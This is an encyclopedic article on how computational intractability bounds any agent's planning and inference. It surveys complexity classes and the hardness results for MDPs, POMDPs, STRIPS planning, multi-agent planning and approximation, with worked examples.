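# Computational intractability of optimal planning and inference as a bound on any agent

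## What it means to call a problem intractable

A problem is computationally intractable if no algorithm solves every case of it within a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the case. Computer scientists began to study intractability in the 1960s, once digital computers were common enough for people to notice that a machine able to solve a problem in principle might need longer than the age of the universe to do so. This work grew into computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

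An intelligent agent has to choose plans, form beliefs from evidence and respond to opponents' moves, and these tasks include some of the problems near the hard end of that ordering. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, a firm, a robot or a program. No known algorithm does any of these tasks efficiently in its general form, and for some versions mathematicians have proved that no efficient algorithm exists. Many writers conclude that no physical agent, however advanced, can be a perfect optimizer, meaning one that takes the action with the highest expected value (the probability-weighted average payoff) in every situation its problem class allows.

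The theorems bear directly on whether agents miss the best action, but whether those misses limit what an agent achieves depends on which cases it meets and how much worse the outcome is when it misses. A chess program that sometimes plays the second-best move may still beat every living player.

### Problems, instances and steps

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite collection of questions of the same form, and an instance is one of those questions. The standard example is SAT, short for satisfiability. An instance of SAT is a logical formula such as "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. The answer here is yes, because the formula is true when a and c are true and b is false. Each bracketed part is a clause, and each variable or negated variable inside it is a literal.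 SAT restricted to formulas with at most three literals per clause is called 3-SAT.

The size of an instance, usually written n, is the number of symbols needed to write it down, though for SAT people often count the variables instead. Planning is difficult in large part because a short description of a world can stand for an enormous number of states. For example, a hundred switches take a hundred symbols to list but have 2^100 possible settings.

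Complexity theorists prefer yes-or-no questions, but an agent's problem seldom takes that form. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues explain in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the usual fix is to set a threshold and ask whether any plan earns at least that much. Anyone who could find the best plan and compute its value could also answer the threshold question, so finding the best plan is no easier.

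How fast an algorithm's number of steps grows limits the size of the problems it can solve in a reasonable time. Suppose a machine carries out 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific supercomputers of the mid-2020s. An algorithm that needs n^3 steps solves an instance with 100 variables in a million steps, which takes a trillionth of a second. An algorithm that tries every assignment of true and false needs 2^n steps, because each new variable doubles the number of assignments. For 100 variables, that is about 1.27 × 10^30 steps, which takes about 40,000 years. The same search takes about a second with 60 variables, two weeks with 80, and 42 billion years with 120, which is about three times the age of the universe.

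Faster hardware hardly helps. In the same 40,000 years, a machine a thousand times faster could search only ten more variables, 110 instead of 100, because each added variable doubles the work and 2^10 is 1,024. With the n^3 algorithm, the same upgrade raises the number of variables it can handle in a given time from 100 to 1,000. Better algorithms than exhaustive search exist. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

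Theorists distinguish polynomial growth (n, n^2, n^3 and so on) from exponential growth, and call an algorithm efficient if some polynomial in n bounds its running time on every input of size n. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000, which needs 2^10000 steps already at n = 2. He defends the distinction because it stays the same under almost any change in the machine or the encoding of the input, and because an efficient program that calls an efficient subroutine is still efficient. Polynomial time has also matched "fast in practice" often enough for theorists to grow comfortable with it.

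Intractability is defined by the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size. A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time, but it may still have large families of easy instances. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, give the example of 2-SAT, which consists of the SAT instances in which no clause has more than two literals. A polynomial-time algorithm solves all of them. A worst-case result does not show how many instances are as hard as the worst.

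### Reductions and completeness

Proving directly that a problem has no fast algorithm is very hard, so most hardness results are comparisons between problems. These comparisons use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that turns each instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B, so that the answer to x is yes exactly when the answer to f(x) is yes.

The problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match can be translated into SAT. Each country gets three variables, "this country is red", "this country is green" and "this country is blue", and one clause requiring at least one of them to be true. For each border and each colour, another clause forbids both neighbours to have that colour. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes a formula with 150 variables and 410 clauses, and the formula is satisfiable exactly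 when a colouring exists. (If an assignment gives a country two colours, either will do.) A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for map colouring, so SAT is at least as hard as map colouring. To show that a problem is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into it, though beginners often translate in the opposite direction.

A problem is hard for a class of problems if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also a member. Around 1971 Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that SAT is complete for NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The check can be written as a formula with one variable for each bit of the computer's memory at each moment. The clauses require the memory at each moment to follow from the memory at the moment before, and the memory at the last moment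 to show the result "yes". The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some proposed solution would pass the check, and its size is polynomial because the check takes polynomially many steps.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, though finding one may take much longer. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. Map colouring, SAT, the general version of this problem and tens of thousands of others all reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for them all.

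### The classes in order

The table runs from the easiest class that matters here to problems that no algorithm solves at all.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems solvable in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Problems whose solutions are checkable in polynomial time | Does any assignment make this formula true? |
| #P | Counting versions of NP problems | How many assignments make this formula true? |
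| PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory | If two players set the variables in turn, can the first force the formula to come out true? |
| EXPTIME | Problems solvable in exponential time | Does this program halt on this input within k steps, with k in binary? |
| NEXP | Problems whose solutions are checkable in exponential time | Can these types of tile cover an n-by-n board, with n in binary, so that neighbours fit? |
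| Undecidable | Problems with no algorithm that always halts with the right answer | Does this program ever halt on this input? |

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem may ignore the proposed solution. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because one exists exactly when the count is above zero. The answers in #P are numbers, so strictly it is not one of the yes-or-no classes, but polynomial memory is enough to compute them because a machine can try the candidates one at a time, reusing the same space and keeping a tally. A machine with m bits of memory can hold at most 2^m different contents, so if it runs for much more than 2^m steps, it must repeat itself and loop forever. PSPACE therefore lies inside EXPTIME. EXPTIME lies inside NEXP for the same reason that P lies inside NP.

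The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, shows that a machine with sufficiently more time can solve more problems, and so that P and EXPTIME differ. Consider whether a program M, run on its own text, outputs "yes" within 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text. Running M for that long answers the question in exponential time. Suppose a program K could answer it in polynomial time. One could then write a program D that takes the text of M, runs K on it and outputs the opposite of K's answer. D also runs in polynomial time, and with enough filler in D's text that time is less than 2^n. When D runs on its own text, both possible outputs lead to a contradiction. If D outputs "yes", it does so within 2^n steps, so K outputs "yes" and D must output "no". If D outputs "no", K outputs "no" and D must output "yes". K therefore cannot exist. Alan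 Turing used the same method in 1936, without the time limit, to show that no program can determine for every program whether it halts.

The method compares different amounts of one resource. It cannot compare time with memory, or finding a solution with checking one, so nobody has been able to use it to prove P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE, both of which were still open in December 2026. PSPACE ≠ EXPTIME and EXPTIME ≠ NEXP are also unproved. Since P differs from EXPTIME, at least one class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody knows which. In the results about agents, a problem that is hard for EXPTIME or NEXP is therefore provably intractable, while an NP-complete problem is intractable only if P ≠ NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem only if P ≠ PSPACE.

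### The argument about agents

The suspicion that perfect choice requires too much computation is older than complexity theory. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence people could calculate as well as the rational actor of economics must in choices of any complexity. He estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10^24 ways, and found that a player looking only for a good enough move could examine fewer than 100 of these continuations.

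Simon's objection was an observation about organisms. Complexity theory allowed later writers to put it as a deduction about any agent whatever:

1. A perfect optimizer takes the best action in every instance of its problem class.
2. The general problems of planning, inference and play are intractable: no algorithm solves all their instances in polynomial time.
3. A physical agent chooses by running some algorithm, and has a limited number of steps before it must act.
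4. Therefore, on some instance, any physical agent either errs or runs out of time, and it is not a perfect optimizer.

Taken strictly, a limit on steps is enough by itself to bound what an agent can do. An agent allowed 10^18 steps cannot multiply two numbers of 10^20 digits each, because it cannot finish reading them, even though multiplication is an easy problem. Russell and Subramanian argue similarly in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfectly rational agents "do not exist for non-trivial environments", because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. They add that a chess program designed to find the right move eventually may take 10^50 times too long. Calling a problem intractable makes the further claim that no moderate increase in resources closes the gap. An agent can always solve a tractable problem if its budget of steps grows as a suitable polynomial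 in the size of the instance, but no polynomial budget is enough for an intractable one.

An intractability result does not identify the instance on which an agent fails, or the size of that instance. One example is a result that Michael Rabin used in 1974 to argue for limits on artificial intelligence. It concerns statements about the integers that involve addition but not multiplication, and it needs no unproved assumption. As Dean and Naibo state it, for every algorithm that decides such statements there is a length n0 such that, at every length n greater than n0, some statement takes the algorithm more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a fixed positive constant. The value of n0 depends on the algorithm, and the theorem does not specify it.

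If a polynomial-time program failed on only finitely many instances of a problem, a programmer could store the right answers to those instances in a table and have a polynomial-time program that never failed. So every polynomial-time program fails on infinitely many instances of an intractable problem, though possibly only on instances too large for anyone ever to encounter. For EXPTIME-hard problems, the proof of the time hierarchy theorem yields a failing instance for any given polynomial-time program, but that instance encodes a question about the program's own output, which an agent is unlikely to encounter.

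In an earlier essay, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson considered treating the intractability of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics. In his numerical version, no physical procedure can decide in general, with probability at least 2/3 and within 10^80 seconds, whether a network of 10^8 points contains 10^7 that are all joined to one another. This is a conjecture about nature, and it does not rule out deciding the question for any particular network.

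A problem can be undecidable in general while particular instances of it are solvable, and mathematics has since provided an example. Dean and Naibo apply the argument to the problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from the axioms of mathematics, which is undecidable, and conclude that artificial intelligence will not make open questions much easier to settle. They grant that the questions mathematicians care about might be easier than arbitrary ones, and mention the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 mathematicians proved it with the help of AI. This is consistent with the undecidability theorem, which concerns all statements at once and did not show how hard this one would be. Fortnow, whose post on Computational Complexity was prompted by the proof, is convinced that P ≠ NP and sees no conflict between that and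 programs that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

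## Planning with a fixed number of steps

An agent that always sees the state of the world can compute its best plan in polynomial time if the problem lists every state separately. The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, a, s') that action a in state s leads to state s', and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows T and R before it starts, acts for a fixed number of steps called the horizon, and tries to maximize its expected total reward. It needs a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, because it cannot know in advance which states it will reach.

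*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. Suppose the agent earns 1 if the castle stands at the end and 0 otherwise.

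Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman published in 1957, solves such problems backwards from the last step. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected reward the agent can still earn from state s with t steps left. The Bellman equation computes it from the values for t-1 steps:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ_s' T(s, a, s') × V_(t-1)(s') ]

With one step left, the agent should build, which works with probability 1/4 without a moat and 1/2 with one. With two steps left and no moat, building first succeeds with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, while digging first succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 6/16. With three steps left, building first is still better, with probability 37/64 compared with 36/64 for digging first.

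The method is fast because the agent computes each value once and then reuses it. If there are at most K states, K actions and K steps, there are at most K^2 values, and each takes about K^2 operations to compute. The total is proportional to K^4, as Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) note in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. For K = 10, the agent needs about 10,000 operations to choose among 10^100 policies.

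Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is also P-complete, so using many processors in parallel probably cannot speed it up greatly. But when each action has only one possible outcome, parallel machines can solve it very fast.

### Hidden states

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent does not see the state. When action a leads to state s', the agent receives observation o with probability O(s', a, o), and several states may produce the same observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an agent in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east or west goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1. If the agent runs into the end of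 the corridor, it stays where it is.

Such an agent can keep a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

b'(s') = O(s', a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The numerator is the probability of arriving in s' and observing o there. The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal. Square 2 gets 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3, from the case where the agent started on square 1. Square 4 also gets 0.3, from the case where it started there and hit the wall, and square 1 gets 0.067. Dividing by their sum, 0.667, gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for squares 1 to 4.

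Updating the belief takes about n² multiplications for n states, so keeping track of it takes little computation when the problem lists its states. The belief also contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation holds for that MDP. Planning is difficult because there can be so many beliefs. With two actions and two observations, there are 4^t possible histories after t steps, and each may lead to a different belief.

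The number of policies grows faster still. A policy for a POMDP is a tree that starts with an action, branches on the observation that follows, has another action on each branch, and so on. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives the number of these trees for k steps as |A|^((|O|^k - 1)/(|O| - 1)), where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 policies for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and 2,147,483,648 for five. A machine that examined 10^18 policies a second would need nine seconds for six steps and about five trillion years for seven.

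Exhaustive search does unnecessary work because many policy trees are never the best choice. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward yields 10, opening the tiger's door yields -100, and listening yields -1 and gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the reward is behind it, since 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 100 = -1, the same as listening. For two steps there are 27 policy trees, but only five are useful, meaning best for some belief. An algorithm that discards the others early can avoid a lot of computation. Even so, if an algorithm could always compute the useful trees for one more step in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of useful trees, randomized algorithms could solve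 every problem in NP efficiently.

### The PSPACE proof

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that choosing the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. As restated in *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), the result covers horizons polynomial in the size of the input. Polynomial memory is enough because a machine can work through the histories one at a time, storing only the beliefs along the current history and some running totals.

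To show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, they reduced to it the PSPACE-complete game in which two players set the variables of a formula in turn. The first player's variables are marked "there is" and the opponent's "for all", and the formula counts as true if the first player can always make every clause true. The reduction builds a POMDP that runs as follows:

1. A random draw selects one clause, all being equally likely. The agent does not learn which.
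2. The variables come up in order. The agent sets each "there is" variable to true or false.
3. A fair coin sets each "for all" variable, and the agent sees the result.
4. The state records whether the selected clause has come true yet. The agent does not see this record.
5. At the end, the agent pays 1 if the selected clause is false, and nothing otherwise.

For the formula "there is x, for all y, there is z: (x or y) and (not-y or z) and (y or not-z)", the agent can set x to true, wait for y, and then give z the same value as y. All three clauses are then true whichever value the coin gives y, so the agent never incurs a penalty.

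Suppose the agent has to choose z before it sees y. If it chooses z = true, the third clause fails when y is false. If it chooses z = false, the second clause fails when y is true. Either way, the agent incurs a cost when the clause that can fail is selected, which has probability 1/3, and the coin gives y the value that makes it fail, which has probability 1/2. Its expected cost is therefore 1/6. The best policy has to let z depend on the observation.

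The same reasoning works for any formula. If the formula is true, the agent can follow the winning strategy and incur no cost. If it is false, every policy leaves some clause false for some sequence of coin tosses. That clause and that sequence occur together with positive probability, so the expected cost is positive. The lowest expected cost is therefore zero exactly when the formula is true, and any algorithm that computes it can decide whether the formula is true.

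The clause has to stay hidden because an agent that knew it could make just that clause true, and so avoid any penalty even on "there is z: (z) and (not-z)", which is false. Selecting a single clause also keeps the POMDP small. The state needs to record only the clause, the next variable, whether the clause is true so far, and a little bookkeeping. With 4,000 clauses and 1,000 variables, this takes a small multiple of eight million states, whereas recording every variable's value would take 2^1000. The horizon is also short, at 2n + 2 steps for n variables, a figure that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis corrected in an *Erratum*.

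When the formula is false, the agent's expected cost may be only slightly above zero. With 4,000 clauses and 50 "for all" variables, one failing combination of values for those variables adds 1/(4,000 × 2^50) to the expected cost. The proof shows that it is hard to tell such a small cost from zero, so the hardness of near-optimal planning needs a separate argument.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent probably cannot follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it acts, even if it had unlimited time to compute beforehand. Storing the whole policy does not solve this because, as *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) points out, an optimal policy can take exponential space to describe. With two possible observations at each step, a policy tree for 30 steps has more than a billion entries.

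### Compact descriptions

A world with a hundred switches has too many states to list, so planners usually describe states by the facts that hold in them. The best-known notation is STRIPS, named after a 1971 planning program. An action in STRIPS has preconditions, which are facts that must be true or false before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. The agent knows the initial state, and the outcome of every action is certain. Even so, Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete.

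His hardness proof turns a computation that uses polynomial memory into a planning problem. Facts describe the contents of each memory cell, and there is one action for each elementary operation the machine can perform at each cell. The goal is for the machine to finish with the answer "yes", so a plan exists exactly when the machine gives that answer.

Bylander showed that polynomial memory is enough by repeatedly halving the plan. A plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another if each half of the journey, to and from some middle state, can be made within N/2 steps. A machine can try every middle state in turn and apply the same test to each half. With 100 facts there are 2^100 states, so N never needs to exceed 2^100, and about 100 halvings reduce it to a single step. The machine stores only a few states for each halving, or tens of thousands of bits in all, though it may run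 for an extremely long time.

Plans can be exponentially long. Suppose an agent can turn on a switch only when all the switches to its right are on, and doing so turns those off. The switches then count in binary, so getting n switches from all off to all on takes 2^n - 1 actions. An agent with a deadline can't use a plan that long. If the number of steps allowed is polynomial in the size of the problem description, a computer can check a proposed plan in polynomial time, so deciding whether a plan exists is in NP.

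Bylander found that only severe restrictions make planning easy. The problem stays PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes NP-complete if actions can only make facts true, because a plan then never needs more steps than there are facts. It becomes polynomial if actions have no preconditions, or if each action has a single effect and never requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks on a table, a standard test problem for planners, meets this last condition.

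One apparently simple case, in which each action has one precondition and one effect, was still open in February 2026. Planning in this case is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP. It would be in NP if the length of the shortest plan were always polynomial in the size of the problem. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a SAT solver to find the most actions that any solvable problem with a given number of facts requires. They got 29 actions for five facts and 39 for six. The six-fact computation took about two weeks on one processor core.

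Bylander argued from his results that intractable theories cannot explain intelligence, because "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". On this view, people and animals that plan successfully must be solving something easier than the general planning problem. He accepted that methods that solve most instances are legitimate when partial or approximate solutions are good enough.

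Compact problems become harder when actions have uncertain outcomes. Littman and colleagues report that deciding whether a good enough policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, and therefore provably intractable, even if the agent always sees the state. With a polynomial horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Both results allow policies too large to write down.

Littman and colleagues therefore asked how hard it is to find a good plan of polynomial size. Even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is difficult, because 100 actions with two possible outcomes each can turn out in 2^100 ways. This evaluation is complete for PP, a class closely related to #P that contains problems of deciding whether more than half of the possible outcomes are favourable. Finding a good sequence is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation.

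For POMDPs, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* gives the same two classes, PP for computing a small policy's expected reward and NP^PP for finding the best small policy. Limiting the policy's size therefore lowers the complexity of planning from PSPACE to NP^PP, but the best small policy may have a lower expected reward than the best policy overall. In the formula game above, having no room to remember y lowers the expected reward by 1/6.

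Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) catalogued many such combinations in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*. The hardest are complete for the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Their 2000 article, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, attributes the differences in difficulty to factors including how much the agent observes, how succinct the description is and what kind of policy the agent may use.

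### Several agents

Robots in a team often have to act on separate information because they cannot exchange everything they observe. Bernstein and colleagues modelled this with the decentralized POMDP, in which agents receive their own observations, act simultaneously and share a single reward. They proved that planning for two agents is NEXP-complete, and therefore provably intractable, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This remains true when the two agents' observations together reveal the state completely.

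A single agent can plan for each observation separately, because what it does after one observation has no effect on what happens after another. Two agents cannot plan this way, because the first agent's action has to suit everything the second may have observed. A change to one branch of the first agent's policy may therefore require changes to many branches of the second's. With two actions and two observations per agent, there are 2^62 pairs of policies over five steps, or about 4.6 × 10^18.

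Bernstein and colleagues prove hardness by translating the tiling problem, the earlier example of a problem in NEXP, into a planning problem for two agents. A short input can describe a board with 2^100 squares. In the planning problem, a random process draws two squares and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The agents are penalized if they have the same square and name different tiles, or if their squares are neighbours and the tiles do not fit. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they agree in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board and answer from it.

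The process cannot store the positions of both squares in its state, because that would require exponentially many states. Instead, it stores one randomly chosen bit of each position, and the agents must later repeat their positions bit by bit. An agent that misreports its position risks a penalty, since it does not know which bit was stored. The process compares the repeated bits as they arrive to determine whether the squares are the same or adjacent.

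### What makes planning hard

| Planning problem | Complexity | Intractable? |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with listed states | P-complete | No |
| POMDP without any observations | NP-complete | If P ≠ NP |
| POMDP with listed states, polynomial horizon | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| STRIPS, plans of any length | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| Compact MDP, polynomial horizon | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
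| Compact MDP, no limit on the horizon | EXPTIME-complete | Yes, proved |
| Two agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Yes, proved |

Hidden states alone do not account for the PSPACE result. If the agent observes nothing, the problem is only NP-complete, because a plan is a fixed sequence of actions that is short enough to guess and check. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) lists other NP-complete cases. In one, actions and observations are deterministic, so each possible initial state leads to a single history and the policy has few branches. In another, the agent at each step sees either the true state or nothing, and the probability of seeing it is the same in every state. The policy then needs only one action for each combination of the last state seen, when it was seen and the current time.

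The problem is PSPACE-hard again if the agent also receives other informative observations between sightings of the true state, even when it sees that state half the time. Bovy and colleagues prove this using the branch on which the agent never sees the state and must play the formula game as before. That branch is improbable, since the probability of missing the state eight times in a row is 1/256, but a perfect optimizer must act correctly on it too. The problem is hard because the agent must prepare different actions for exponentially many histories.

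A compact description makes a problem harder relative to the size of its input. If someone wrote out all 2^100 states of a compact MDP, dynamic programming would run in time polynomial in the length of that list. The number of operations would be the same as before, but no agent could read the list or finish the computation.

Separate information matters because agents that shared every observation immediately could plan as a single agent. If their combined observations also revealed the state, they would face an ordinary MDP. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for agents that share what they know every K steps. It also uses dynamic programming, but the number of states it must consider grows doubly exponentially with K.

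## Planning without a fixed end, and near-optimal plans

When an agent cannot see the state and has no deadline, planning is undecidable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left this case open in 1987. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The proof adapts an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata.

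### Plans as strings

A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of letters. For each state and letter, it has a fixed probability of moving to each state. Some states are accepting, and the probability that the machine accepts a string is the probability that it is in an accepting state after the last letter. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the machine accepts any string with a probability above a threshold such as 1/2. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that this problem is undecidable.

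An automaton becomes a planning problem if each letter is treated as an action of an agent that has no sensors. One more action, "stop", takes the agent to a goal if the automaton is in an accepting state and to a dead end otherwise. Since the agent observes nothing, its plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which is a string. The plan reaches the goal with the same probability that the automaton accepts the string, so an algorithm for the planning problem would also solve the emptiness problem. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) uses a similar translation to show that it is undecidable whether an agent can be certain of a long-run average reward above 1/2.

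Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found another proof of the theorem about automata in 1989. Rote (2024) sets it out in detail in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. The proof starts from programs whose only data are two counters, which they can raise by one, lower by one or test for zero. Such programs can simulate any other program, so it is undecidable whether they halt. The proof builds an automaton that reads strings that are supposed to record a complete run of the program, with a counter value of *n* written as a block of *n* symbols. The automaton can check everything in the record except whether the counter values are right from one step to the next, because its memory is finite and the blocks can be arbitrarily long.

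The automaton compares the lengths of two blocks by tossing coins. It tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in one block, an orange coin twice for each symbol in the other, and a blue and a green coin once each for every symbol in either block. If the red or the orange coin comes up heads every time and neither the blue nor the green coin does, this counts as evidence that the lengths differ. The reverse counts as evidence that they match. If the blocks are equally long, the automaton tosses all four coins equally often, so both results are equally likely. For lengths of 10 and 22, it tosses the red coin 20 times but the blue and green coins 32 times each. The red coin comes up all heads with probability 2^-20, and the blue or the green coin does so with probability at most 2^-31, so evidence of a difference is about 2,000 times as likely as evidence of a match. The automaton also tracks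 the difference in length modulo 12, so it detects any difference that is not a multiple of 12.

Most comparisons have no result, because usually no coin comes up heads on every toss. The automaton judges a record correct only if every comparison in it indicates a match, and false only if every comparison indicates a difference. Both judgements are extremely rare, so the string has to repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" and rejects after ten judgements of "false", or when the string ends. If the program halts, the automaton accepts a string with enough copies of the true record with probability above 0.99, since the probability of ten "false" judgements before any "correct" one is only 1/1,024. If the program never halts, every record contains an error, and the automaton rejects every string with probability at least 0.99.

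Even a rough estimate of the best plan's chance of success is therefore uncomputable. An algorithm that always came within 0.4 of the true probability could tell 0.99 from 0.01, and so determine whether any given program halts. But the plans in this proof are extremely long. Rote estimates that a program halting after m steps requires about 5 × 4^(m^2) copies of its record, or 8 × 10^60 copies for ten steps.

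Exact comparison with a threshold is undecidable even for very small problems. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), Rote constructed a seven-state automaton for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting distribution. In planning terms, the world and the actions are fixed, and only the agent's initial belief varies.

If a good enough plan exists, a search can find it by trying all sequences of actions in order of length and computing each one's chance of success. But as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) note in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, the search may never stop if no such plan exists. No computable limit on plan length can fix this, because an algorithm could then decide whether a good enough plan exists by trying every plan up to the limit, and that question is undecidable.

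### Cutting off the distant future

Madani and colleagues proved that planning is undecidable for an agent that acts forever, whether it is scored by total reward (with or without discounting), average reward per step, or the probability of avoiding certain states. Discounting multiplies a reward received t steps from now by β^t, where β is below 1. A constant risk of being shut down has the same effect, since an agent that survives each step with probability 0.95 has probability 0.95^t of surviving to collect that reward.

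The abstract of the 1999 paper extends the results to approximation without making an exception for discounting. In the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), Madani and colleagues limit that extension to undiscounted objectives. Approximation is possible with discounting because the distant future is worth so little. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything from step N onwards is worth at most

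β^N + β^(N+1) + β^(N+2) + ... = β^N / (1 - β)

With β = 0.95, this is 20 × 0.95^N, which is 0.1015 for N = 103 and 0.0964 for N = 104. An agent that plans optimally for 104 steps and then acts arbitrarily therefore comes within 0.1 of the optimum. Reducing the allowed error to 0.01 adds only 45 steps, but a more patient agent has to look much further ahead. With an allowed error of 0.1, it needs 688 steps for β = 0.99 and 9,206 for β = 0.999.

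Only the exact comparison with a threshold remains undecidable. An algorithm can plan over increasingly long horizons, narrowing the interval that contains the optimum. If the optimum is above or below the threshold, the interval eventually excludes the threshold and the algorithm can stop. If they are equal, the algorithm runs forever, and no other method can identify every such tie.

The automaton problem shows how little an agent can lose by not knowing whether a better plan exists. Suppose stopping in an accepting state gives a reward of 1 and stopping in any other state gives -1. A string of length L that the machine accepts with probability p is then worth β^L × (2p - 1), and never stopping is worth 0. The best plan is worth more than 0 exactly when the machine accepts some string with probability above 1/2, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine. But if the shortest such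 string has 200 letters, an agent with β = 0.95 that never stops loses at most 0.95^200, or about 0.00004.

Cutting off the horizon makes approximation computable, but not necessarily feasible. With two actions and two observations, there are 4^104 histories of 104 steps, or about 4 × 10^62. The problem is formally tractable when the discount, the largest reward and the allowed error are all fixed, because the number of histories is then a polynomial in the numbers of actions and observations, but for a 104-step horizon that polynomial has degree 104 in each.

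### Guarantees for near-optimal plans

The PSPACE proof in the previous section left open whether a nearly optimal plan is easy to find, since a false formula in that proof can lower the agent's reward only slightly. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) largely settled the question in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee some fixed fraction of the optimal reward on every instance, whether 90 percent or 1 percent.

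| What the policy may depend on | Horizon and reward | Can an efficient algorithm guarantee a fixed fraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | Finite, or infinite with discounted or average reward | Only if P = NP |
| Time step only, with no observations | Finite | Only if P = NP |
| Whole history | Finite | Only if P = PSPACE |
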